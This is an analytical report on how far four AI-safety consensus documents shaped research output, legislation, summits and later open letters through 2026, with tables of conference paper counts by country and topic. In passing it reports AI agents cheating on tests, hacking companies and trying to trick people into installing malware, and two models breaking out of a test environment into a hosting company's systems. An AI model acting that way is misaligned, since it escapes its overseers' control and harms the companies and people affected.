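The safety share almost tripled in the first year that the Statement could have affected. It had grown by about 29% a year from 2020 to 2023. At that rate, the three conferences would have accepted about 175 safety papers in 2024, but they accepted 370. The faster growth from 2022 to 2023 would predict about 215. So 2024 had roughly 150 to 200 more safety papers than expected, although forecasts from a trend that starts with 26 papers are unreliable.

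The release of new models explains the timing just as well. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, which left researchers less than two months to study it before the ICML deadline and less than six before the NeurIPS deadline. Many projects take longer than that, so most of the response to ChatGPT would also have appeared in 2024. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model that university laboratories could study directly. Researchers had two months to use it for ICLR and about ten for NeurIPS. Any effect of the Statement, ChatGPT or Llama 2 would therefore have appeared mostly in 2024, and yearly totals cannot separate them.

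The later documents coincided with slower growth in the safety share, which nearly tripled in 2024, then rose by 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. The slowdown is smaller in percentage points, with gains of 2.6 in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. The Science paper appeared two days before the NeurIPS deadline in May 2024, so 2025 is the first year it could have affected. The second editions of the Report and the Singapore Consensus came too late to affect any paper in the table.

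Growth by country is some evidence that the documents were not the main cause. The last column below is calculated from ETO's figures for safety research and for all AI research.

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles, 2019–2024 | Change in safety's share of the country's AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | Up by about a quarter |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | Up by about half |
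| Canada | 137% | 43% | Up by about two-thirds |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | Up by about two-thirds |
| China | 365% | 119% | More than doubled |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | About five times as high |

Safety's share rose most in India and China, but the Science paper has four authors at Chinese universities and none at Indian ones. If the documents had driven the growth, one might expect it to be strongest in the countries where most of their authors work. The comparison is rough, because India and China started from a low base, ETO's definition includes a lot of ordinary engineering, and most of the period came before the documents. Still, whatever caused this broad growth was at work in many places at once.

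### Which topics grew

If the documents had steered researchers, the topics the documents stress should have grown more than others. Both teams that used language models sorted the safety papers they identified by topic.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
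| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

The documents call for interpretability and robustness research, but both subjects were already popular. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023, before the Statement could have had any effect. Few papers study the topics most closely related to losing control of AI or to AI helping someone build a weapon. Control, scheming, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 101 of the 2,328 papers in the first column and 28 of the 2,182 safety papers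 in *Whose Safety?*.

The Science paper specifically called for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, as did its October 2023 preprint. Research on such evaluations, scheming and monitoring at the three conferences has grown from almost nothing. This growth is the best sign of possible influence in these data, but the numbers are small, and company safety teams and government institutes were working on the same questions. The 2025 Singapore Consensus pointed out that there was too little work on model organisms, and there was still very little in 2026.

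Conference papers are a poor guide to research on some of these topics. A team that finds how a model could help someone make a virus may share the result only with the developer and a government. Much of the research on control appears as preprints or on web forums. The category "control" also probably has Redwood Research's narrow meaning. A paper on switching off a faulty robot, which the Singapore Consensus would count as control, may therefore be in another category or not be classed as safety research at all.

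The Science paper also called for more research on ethical use, and the 2025 edition of the Report had sections on bias and privacy. But ethics papers stayed at about 5% to 7% of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, while the safety share rose more than tenfold. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. The two subjects also overlap little, with only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioning race in the abstract. Researchers did not take up everything the documents recommended, and much of what they did take up was work on language models.

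ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886% over the period. Suppose that one in ten papers on language models is always about safety. If language models go from a tenth of all conference papers to half, safety papers rise from 1% to 5% of the total, although nobody has become more interested in safety. Showing a change of interest would require measuring safety papers as a share of papers on language models, and none of these counts does so.

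### Do the new papers cite the documents?

Nobody seems to have searched the new safety papers for citations to the four documents. For the Science paper, its 232 citations in Scopus give a rough upper limit on how many cite it. The three conferences accepted 1,743 safety papers in 2025 and 2026, the years it could have affected. Even if all 232 citations came from those papers, only about one in eight would cite it. The true figure must be much lower, because policy papers, law reviews and papers at other conferences cite it too. Scopus doesn't index everything, but unless it misses a great many citations, most new safety papers don't cite the Science paper.

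A document can influence research without being cited. Researchers cite the methods and data they build on far more than statements of concern. For example, someone writing about a new jailbreak cites earlier jailbreaks, but has no reason to mention the Statement, even if it persuaded her supervisor that the subject was respectable.

*Whose Safety?*, which criticises the safety field for neglecting racism, uses the documents in another way, as a description of the field. It cites the 2026 edition of the Report to show how the field groups risks, and it takes its list of safety topics partly from a 2025 research agenda by Bengio and others, probably the Singapore Consensus. Its researchers' reasons for doing the study came from elsewhere.

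The abstracts also contain little about the documents' central concern. *Whose Safety?* reports that 37% of the safety papers describe no harm at all, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, not counting general talk of catastrophe. A researcher who had switched topics because of the Statement might be expected to say what disaster her method could help prevent. However, machine-learning papers often don't state motives, and reviewers care more about results.

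### Other reasons to write a safety paper

Access to capable models is the strongest rival explanation to the documents. Before 2023, research on whether AI systems would deceive their developers was mostly theoretical, and few university groups had a capable model to experiment on. Afterwards, a doctoral student could download one and look for the part that makes it refuse harmful requests. The methods in the new papers fit this explanation. Of the safety papers covered in *Whose Safety?*, 37.6% analyse what happens inside a model, which generally requires its parameters, and 21.4% design attacks. Almost 94% measure results automatically, which is cheap and fast, and only 1.1% include a study with human participants.

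These papers also suit an academic career. An attack either works or fails, the results fit in a table, and each new model gives researchers another chance to publish. A department will reward a student for two NeurIPS papers even if nobody there has heard of the Singapore Consensus.

Company demand is harder to measure. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers at the three conferences, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together these make up about a tenth of the total, or less if some papers involved more than one of the companies. But companies may also influence research through the jobs they offer. Alignment training, which helps companies sell their chatbots, is the second-largest topic at the three conferences. A student who wants to work at one of these companies has a good reason to study it, whether or not she worries about extinction.

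Few safety papers acknowledge funding from safety donors. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total, while the Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. The search covered only the opening part of the acknowledgements, so it will have missed some grants, and the sharp rise in giving since 2025 has had little time to produce papers. Still, donors cannot have paid directly for most of the growth up to 2024. Researchers without a listed funder presumably relied on salaries, scholarships and general research grants, which they could have used to study other topics.

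Students' interests probably matter too, though there is little evidence. The organisers of a safety meet-up at ICLR reported that similar events at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300 people. That is a good turnout for a social event but a tiny fraction of the thousands who attend the conferences. Some students may have come to the subject through the Statement, others through ChatGPT, a lecture or a friend.

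Some of the growth may be only relabelling. Before 2022 an author might have called a method for controlling a text generator "controllable generation", and might now call it "alignment" because the word attracts readers and reviewers. The documents could have encouraged this by making safety more respectable, which would produce more safety papers without more safety research. *Whose Safety?* offers some evidence that relabelling does not explain all of the growth. It scored how central safety was to each paper and found that safety became more central to safety papers as their number grew.

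Usable models probably account for most of the 150 to 200 extra papers in 2024. Their availability explains why the growth came that year, largely outside the safety organisations, and was concentrated on interpretability, attacks and training. The Statement also explains the date and the newcomers, but not why they chose those topics over the extreme risks it was about. It may still have helped a little, for example by persuading a sceptical supervisor to accept a project that a student already had the tools to do.

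### What researchers did after a conversation about AI risk

There is some direct evidence on whether arguments about AI risk change what researchers do. In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. The interviews covered the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

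Five to six months later, 86 of the researchers received an email with two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about a dozen people, said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. This suggests that an hour of argument can change what some researchers do. However, none of these dozen had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

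The figures probably exaggerate the effect. The invitations offered payment and did not mention AI safety, which should have helped attract a mixed group, but very few people accepted. Gates thought the low acceptance rate biased the sample towards friendly people, who may also be more inclined to tell an interviewer that the conversation was worthwhile. A "new action" could be anything from starting a project to reading one article. There was no comparison group, so some of the dozen might have done the same without the interview.

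Of the 55 researchers with a recorded answer on whether they would work on alignment research, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said that they had other priorities and skills, that it was not their problem, or that they would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

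The Statement was a single sentence, so it could not have met any of these needs, except perhaps the need for an incentive, if it made the subject more respectable. The Singapore Consensus offers specific research questions, but only since May 2025. The examples in existing systems came from the models, once researchers could catch a chatbot cheating on a test or get it to give dangerous advice. A computer scientist who had turned down alignment in 2022 for lack of examples had one fewer reason to do so in 2024, regardless of which documents she had read.

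A document also influences each reader much less than an hour of personal conversation does, but it reaches far more people. If 20,000 machine-learning researchers heard about the Statement and one in a hundred started a safety project because of it, that would be 200 people, about as many as the extra papers in 2024. The interviews therefore cannot rule out an effect that is too small for any interview study to detect but matters a great deal to the total.

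### What a proper test would need

Testing the documents' influence would require more precise dates than conference years. Preprint servers record the day each paper appears, so a researcher could compare the weeks before and after the Statement appeared on 30 May 2023. A sudden rise in safety papers within days would mostly be relabelling of existing work, since nobody can do a new study that fast. A gradual rise over the next year would be harder to interpret, because Llama 2, released seven weeks after the Statement, could also have contributed.

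Data on rejected papers would also help. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so the safety share of accepted papers can rise because more people write safety papers or because reviewers accept them more readily. ICLR makes rejected submissions public. If the share of safety papers among submissions had stayed level while their acceptance rate rose, the increase would have come from reviewers.

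The list of signers allows another comparison. Some computer science departments had several signers in 2023, and similar departments had none. If the Statement worked by showing researchers that their own colleagues were concerned, non-signers in the first group should have moved towards safety faster than researchers in the second. The departments would have to have been alike beforehand in both their language model research and their interest in safety. Otherwise, the comparison would only show that researchers concerned about safety tend to work in the same departments.

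A full-text search for the four documents would be easy by comparison. The safety papers have already been searched for funders' names as part of the 55,794-paper count, whose code is public, and they could be searched for the documents' titles in the same way. Reading the sentences around each citation would then help separate papers that took a research problem from a document from those that mention it in the introduction.

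The most convincing test would be an experiment. Researchers could pick several thousand authors who have never published on safety, send half of them a short guide to the Singapore priorities in their own subfield, and follow everyone's papers for two years. If the guide raised the share who publish a safety paper from 4% to 6%, about 1,900 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Detecting a rise to only 5% would take about 6,700 in each group. This is feasible, since O'Donovan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 researchers for their survey. A good time to run the experiment would be when a new edition is published, because nobody in either group would have read it yet.

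## Who gained legitimacy from the documents, and what was it used for?

Few ministers can judge for themselves whether an AI system might one day escape human control, yet they have to decide whether to spend money or pass laws in case it does. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) explains why governments in this position turn to experts. They are unsure what a policy will lead to and what other countries will do, and raw data do not help them much, so they need someone to explain how the problem works and the likely results of each choice. Whoever does this can influence what a government believes its interests are.

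Haas called a network of such experts an epistemic community, a term others have since applied to AI safety researchers. Its members may come from different professions, but they share values, standards for judging evidence, beliefs about what causes the problem, and a policy aim. His contributors looked for such networks behind international policy on the ozone layer, nuclear arms control and whaling. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later researchers had applied the idea only to groups of scientists. That would leave out many people named on the AI documents, including philosophers, officials and company staff.

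The Science paper's 25 authors come closest to Haas's definition, since they share an account of the danger and a list of policies. The Report's contributors fit it badly, because they disagree about the causes of some risks and under their rules they cannot recommend policy. The Statement's signers share one judgment about priorities and perhaps nothing else. A politician who says that "the experts agree" may be combining the Science paper's recommendations with the long lists of names on the other two documents.

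People who have never read a document can still find it persuasive because the names are easy to check. A minister will not read all 220 pages of the Report's 2026 edition, but she can quickly see that scientists from rival countries and companies put their names to it. People with such different interests are less likely to share the same bias, so their agreement is a sensible guide if they reached their views separately, but a poor one if the same few people led the drafting each time. Following eminent scientists also protects her from taking the blame alone if the policy fails, because she can say that she took the best advice available.

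Haas also argued that experts gain lasting influence once they hold posts inside ministries and international secretariats, but that what governments do still depends heavily on political power. One of his contributors, who studied the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement worked only in areas away from the main political fights. AI policy was further from such fights in 2023 than it was by 2026, when the United States declined to back the Report.

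### From the Statement to Bletchley

A document shaped a decision if the decision was still open when the document appeared and would probably have been different without it. Many official citations don't meet this test and show only whose support a politician valued.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May 2023, six days before the Statement came out. Their joint statement already listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. When the Statement appeared, Sunak wrote on Twitter that the government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He had already been discussing the subject with these company leaders, and a week is very little time to decide on an international summit, so the Statement may have had less influence than the order of events suggests.

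Sunak quoted the Statement in full in a speech on 26 October, days before the summit, while telling listeners not to lose sleep over the risk. He had announced the summit months earlier, so the quotation could only justify it. But in the same speech he proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the IPCC, to write a report on the state of AI science, and that proposal led to the Report. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had also quoted the Statement in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September, and then called for a body like the IPCC for AI.

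The Statement does not mention a panel, so neither leader got the idea from it, but it gave them a short, quotable reason why the world needed one, with famous names attached. That is probably the most the Statement achieved in government. It did not change the official vocabulary much. The declaration that the United States, China and 26 other countries signed at Bletchley with the EU warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not use the word "extinction".

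### From summits to law

In May 2024, ministers in Seoul went further than the Bletchley text and named models that could evade human oversight as a possible source of severe risk. They had the interim Report, published a few days earlier, but diplomats usually negotiate such texts over weeks, so the ministers' statement and the Report probably drew on the same advice.

The first full edition of the Report was ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and had much less effect. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Governments had commissioned the Report but were not obliged to act on it.

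The European Union turned similar concerns into duties for companies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a company can follow a code of practice to show that it complies. The final version of the code, from July 2025, requires every company that signs its safety chapter to examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These companies must analyse loss of control and document the result even if their engineers find it far-fetched.

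The documents are connected to the code mostly through people who worked on both. Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the Report, was a vice-chair. Neither had to persuade the EU from scratch, because the preamble to the Act already mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes the point to "international approaches", which probably means the Bletchley Declaration and a parallel process among the G7 countries. European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. The summit is therefore more likely than any of the four documents to have shaped the law, though the documents' contributors helped decide what the law would mean in practice.

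In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a safety bill for the largest models, co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the Statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the same categories as the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener then added transparency requirements to a new bill, whose opening findings credit the academics' group, and Newsom signed it in September.

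This is the best example of a consensus document partly shaping a decision. The law was still undecided, and the academics needed a way to classify risks that nobody could dismiss as the work of campaigners. They took one from the Report. The duties came from elsewhere, since the Report recommends none. The case also suggests that the source of an argument matters to politicians. Newsom rejected a bill associated with the Statement's organisers, then accepted a milder one after receiving advice from a group that included a prominent critic of the first.

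More recently, lawmakers have been able to cite events, so they have less need to cite lists of professors. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, spoke for the lead sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws. They asked AI companies to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, with outside verification, because they expected the technology to move faster than government. They justified this request with reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and mentioned none of the four documents.

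### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has taken the idea of an IPCC for AI furthest. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The panel's web page for its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* calls it "first-of-its-kind", although the International AI Safety Report, backed by around 30 countries, had already published two editions.

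The panel warns, as the Report does with its "evidence dilemma", that clear evidence may come too late to act on. Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, so the UN text does not independently confirm the point. It did bring the idea to a much larger audience, because all 193 member states received it before a conference in Geneva that month.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that the panel faces difficulties because governments trust a scientific body more if it listens to them, but scientists trust it less. During the negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted some government guidance and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to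 keep big technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for American ones.

The panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, said it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That is stricter than the Report's procedure, in which the Chair settles disputes, and it should make the findings cautious. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still drew an urgent conclusion from them, telling governments not to delay agreeing on common rules. Ressa said the world could no longer claim not to know.

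So far the panel has given governments a text to discuss, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says a fuller one will follow next year. No government decision can yet be traced to the current text, but it restores some subjects that the 2026 edition of the Report left out, including human rights and the environment.

### Who gained

Extreme risk from AI gained legitimacy as an academic subject, and Eric Horvitz's record shows how far opinion has moved. In 2009, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its interim report described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems could improve AI so fast that years of progress would take months. In September 2026 Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, co-wrote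 a paper urging governments to prepare for one. The four documents may have made this easier for him, but the AI systems of 2026 are a better explanation, since nothing like them existed in 2009.

Organisations that work on safety gained access to AI companies and lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety was a small nonprofit when it gathered the signatures of the three company chiefs, and a year later its political arm was co-sponsoring legislation in California. The first author of the 2026 paper works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, and his co-authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI. Such cooperation would have been unlikely when most academics considered the subject fringe. Donors were also giving these organisations far more money, so the signatures explain only part of their rise.

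Gains for university signers are hard to see except among the most prominent. Bengio has a post in almost every official AI safety project, but he was eminent long before the documents. No source shows that an ordinary professor got a grant or a job because she had signed the Statement. Some of the professors became company executives. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the Science paper, signed a public letter in July 2026 as vice presidents of Meta and Google respectively.

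Host governments gained standing with little effort. Britain got a world summit and a secretariat. Singapore has no leading AI company, but its officials chair the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. *Strengthening global AI Safety* does not name a government that has changed its plans because of the Singapore Consensus, so the clearest benefit is to Singapore's reputation as a place where Americans and Chinese can meet.

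Companies gained a reputation for responsibility, which is the most debatable of the benefits. Critics said in 2023 that the executives who signed the Statement had risked nothing, and there was little evidence against this at the time, though there is more now. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also asked Congress for the power to halt dangerous models, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

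Those rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, so the proposal is not purely cosmetic. But a company near the front has less to lose if everybody slows down. Anthropic had listed its shares two weeks earlier, and on the day of the essay they rose by more than 10%, recovering from a fall the week before. Safety talk and commercial success are therefore compatible, but this does not prove that Amodei is insincere or that he is making a sacrifice.

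### Does a consensus narrow the debate?

Haas saw a danger in his own theory, which was that experts who frame an issue first can steer later negotiations towards the outcomes they prefer. In a footnote he added that a shared belief can do harm even when those who hold it mean well, and he pointed to a study of the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War. European military planners broadly but wrongly agreed that whoever attacked first would have the advantage, and their agreement made war more likely.

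The EU code is an example of framing. A company that signs the safety chapter must always examine loss of control, but it must examine discrimination only if its own review identifies it as a systemic risk. Someone who thinks biased systems do more harm today could fairly say that the safety community's list of risks has become law.

Defenders can reply that the AI Act covers discrimination in separate rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending, so a code for the most powerful models need not repeat them. The UN panel also covers human rights. The documents have not silenced anyone either. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter that Microsoft had organised in defence of open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few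 of them concentrates power. The debate about AI policy has grown since 2023, though a larger share of it now concerns what the most powerful systems might do.

### Three later appeals

| Appeal | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 50,000 people | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | No American ban |
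| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 company employees at launch | American support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | Friendly replies from companies, detailed policy proposals |
| Paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026 | 22 authors | Compulsory reporting, auditors inside companies, ways to limit the pace, emergency plans | A government that still preferred voluntary cooperation |

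The Future of Life Institute organised the first of these, and AI Safety Newsletter reported the number of signers. The signers wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Under the first condition, the prohibition could not end without expert agreement, but the signers did not say who would establish that a consensus existed. Neither the Report nor the Singapore Consensus has a voting procedure. The UN panel comes closest to a body that could establish a consensus, but its members have no mandate to authorise anything.

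The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the Statement in 2023, did not sign this one, presumably because a ban would have stopped their main project. The Statement had not required them to do anything.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, made a request that company leaders could accept. It asked Washington to help develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, without asking anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

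John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need coordination. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase three years earlier. Common knowledge matters here because no company wants to slow down alone. But in a copy of the launch list by akrolsmir (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, which makes the list less useful for establishing common knowledge. Some employees apparently still thought that signing could hurt them, even with their own chief scientists on the list.

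OpenAI replied that the world would at some point need to pace AI development, and Anthropic pointed to its own research, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. He was also under pressure because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

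The most useful response to the letter was a think tank's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues accepted only some of the letter's claims. They found good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They turned the letter's single request into 23 proposals that would be worth having even if the danger never came, such as better technology for verifying agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Khan had represented the United States on the Report's advisory panel, so he knew this evidence well.

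ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that by December 2026 several groups had worked on how the United States might slow AI development and what China would do. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. Policy researchers have begun to design the tools that the letter's signers asked for, though only some of these researchers were responding to the letter.

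*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) set out the third appeal. Seven of its 22 authors, including Bengio and Hinton, had also written the 2024 Science paper. Thirteen of the 22 have a university post, compared with 24 of 25 in 2024, and four work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. All the company staff signed in a personal capacity.

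The argument for an intelligence explosion rests on a feedback loop. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, while copies of a capable AI system could add the equivalent of millions. Progress will speed up with each round if doubling the research workforce produces systems that can do more than twice as much research, and slow down if it produces less than that. The paper accepts that scarce computing hardware, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate could all prevent an explosion.

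The 2026 signers asked for more specific measures than earlier signers had. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists figures that companies would have to report, including the share of research they have automated and how they divide their research spending. Under the proposal, governments could limit how fast capabilities grow and stop high-stakes experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to outside evaluators, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, but the proposed measures would be mandatory.

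Axios covered the paper on 28 September (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026). The news from Washington a day later was discouraging. The White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Officials must have prepared the order and the accord before the paper appeared, so neither was a reply to it.

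The November elections may matter more than any of the three appeals. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He calls AI perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash. President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats.

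### Too many letters?

People have complained about the number of open letters on AI since at least 2024. That June, after employees of OpenAI and other companies had asked for a right to warn the public, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told Fast Company that she was fatigued and had not signed a few letters she agreed with because they were blurring together (*OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI*). She also thought that large coalitions produce vague wording because the signers disagree about what they can accept. Andrew Brodsky, who studies workplace communication at the University of Texas, said that many letters would get lost because people's attention is limited.

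Events in July 2026 seem to prove him right. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) listed the employees' letter, the companies' appeal for open models, a call by a group of economists for stronger regulation, and an essay in which Hassabis proposed a new standards body. A senator's assistant who received all four could have found support for almost any position. OpenAI signed the open-model letter, while its chief scientist signed the employees' letter. The two requests are compatible, but a busy reader might not notice that.

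Yet the employees' letter, which came after three years of similar appeals, drew replies from two of the largest companies and a detailed policy analysis. Part of the reason was its timing, so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. Another was who signed it. One more letter from Bengio and Hinton would have added little, because their views were already well known, but this one came from more than a thousand employees of the companies building the systems. The newsletter *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, argued that even to readers who might reject the request, the letter showed how many insiders expected automated research to speed up soon and were frightened of the result.

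Letters also work better when the signers can act if they are refused. In November 2023, after OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, hundreds of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He was back within days. The professors who signed the Statement had no comparable leverage over governments.

Signers may tire of these documents before readers do. Schneier decided after the Statement that he should stop signing group texts, and Mitchell has not signed some letters whose content she supported. If others do the same, the lists will increasingly consist of people who sign readily, and readers will be able to infer even less about a person's beliefs from a missing name.
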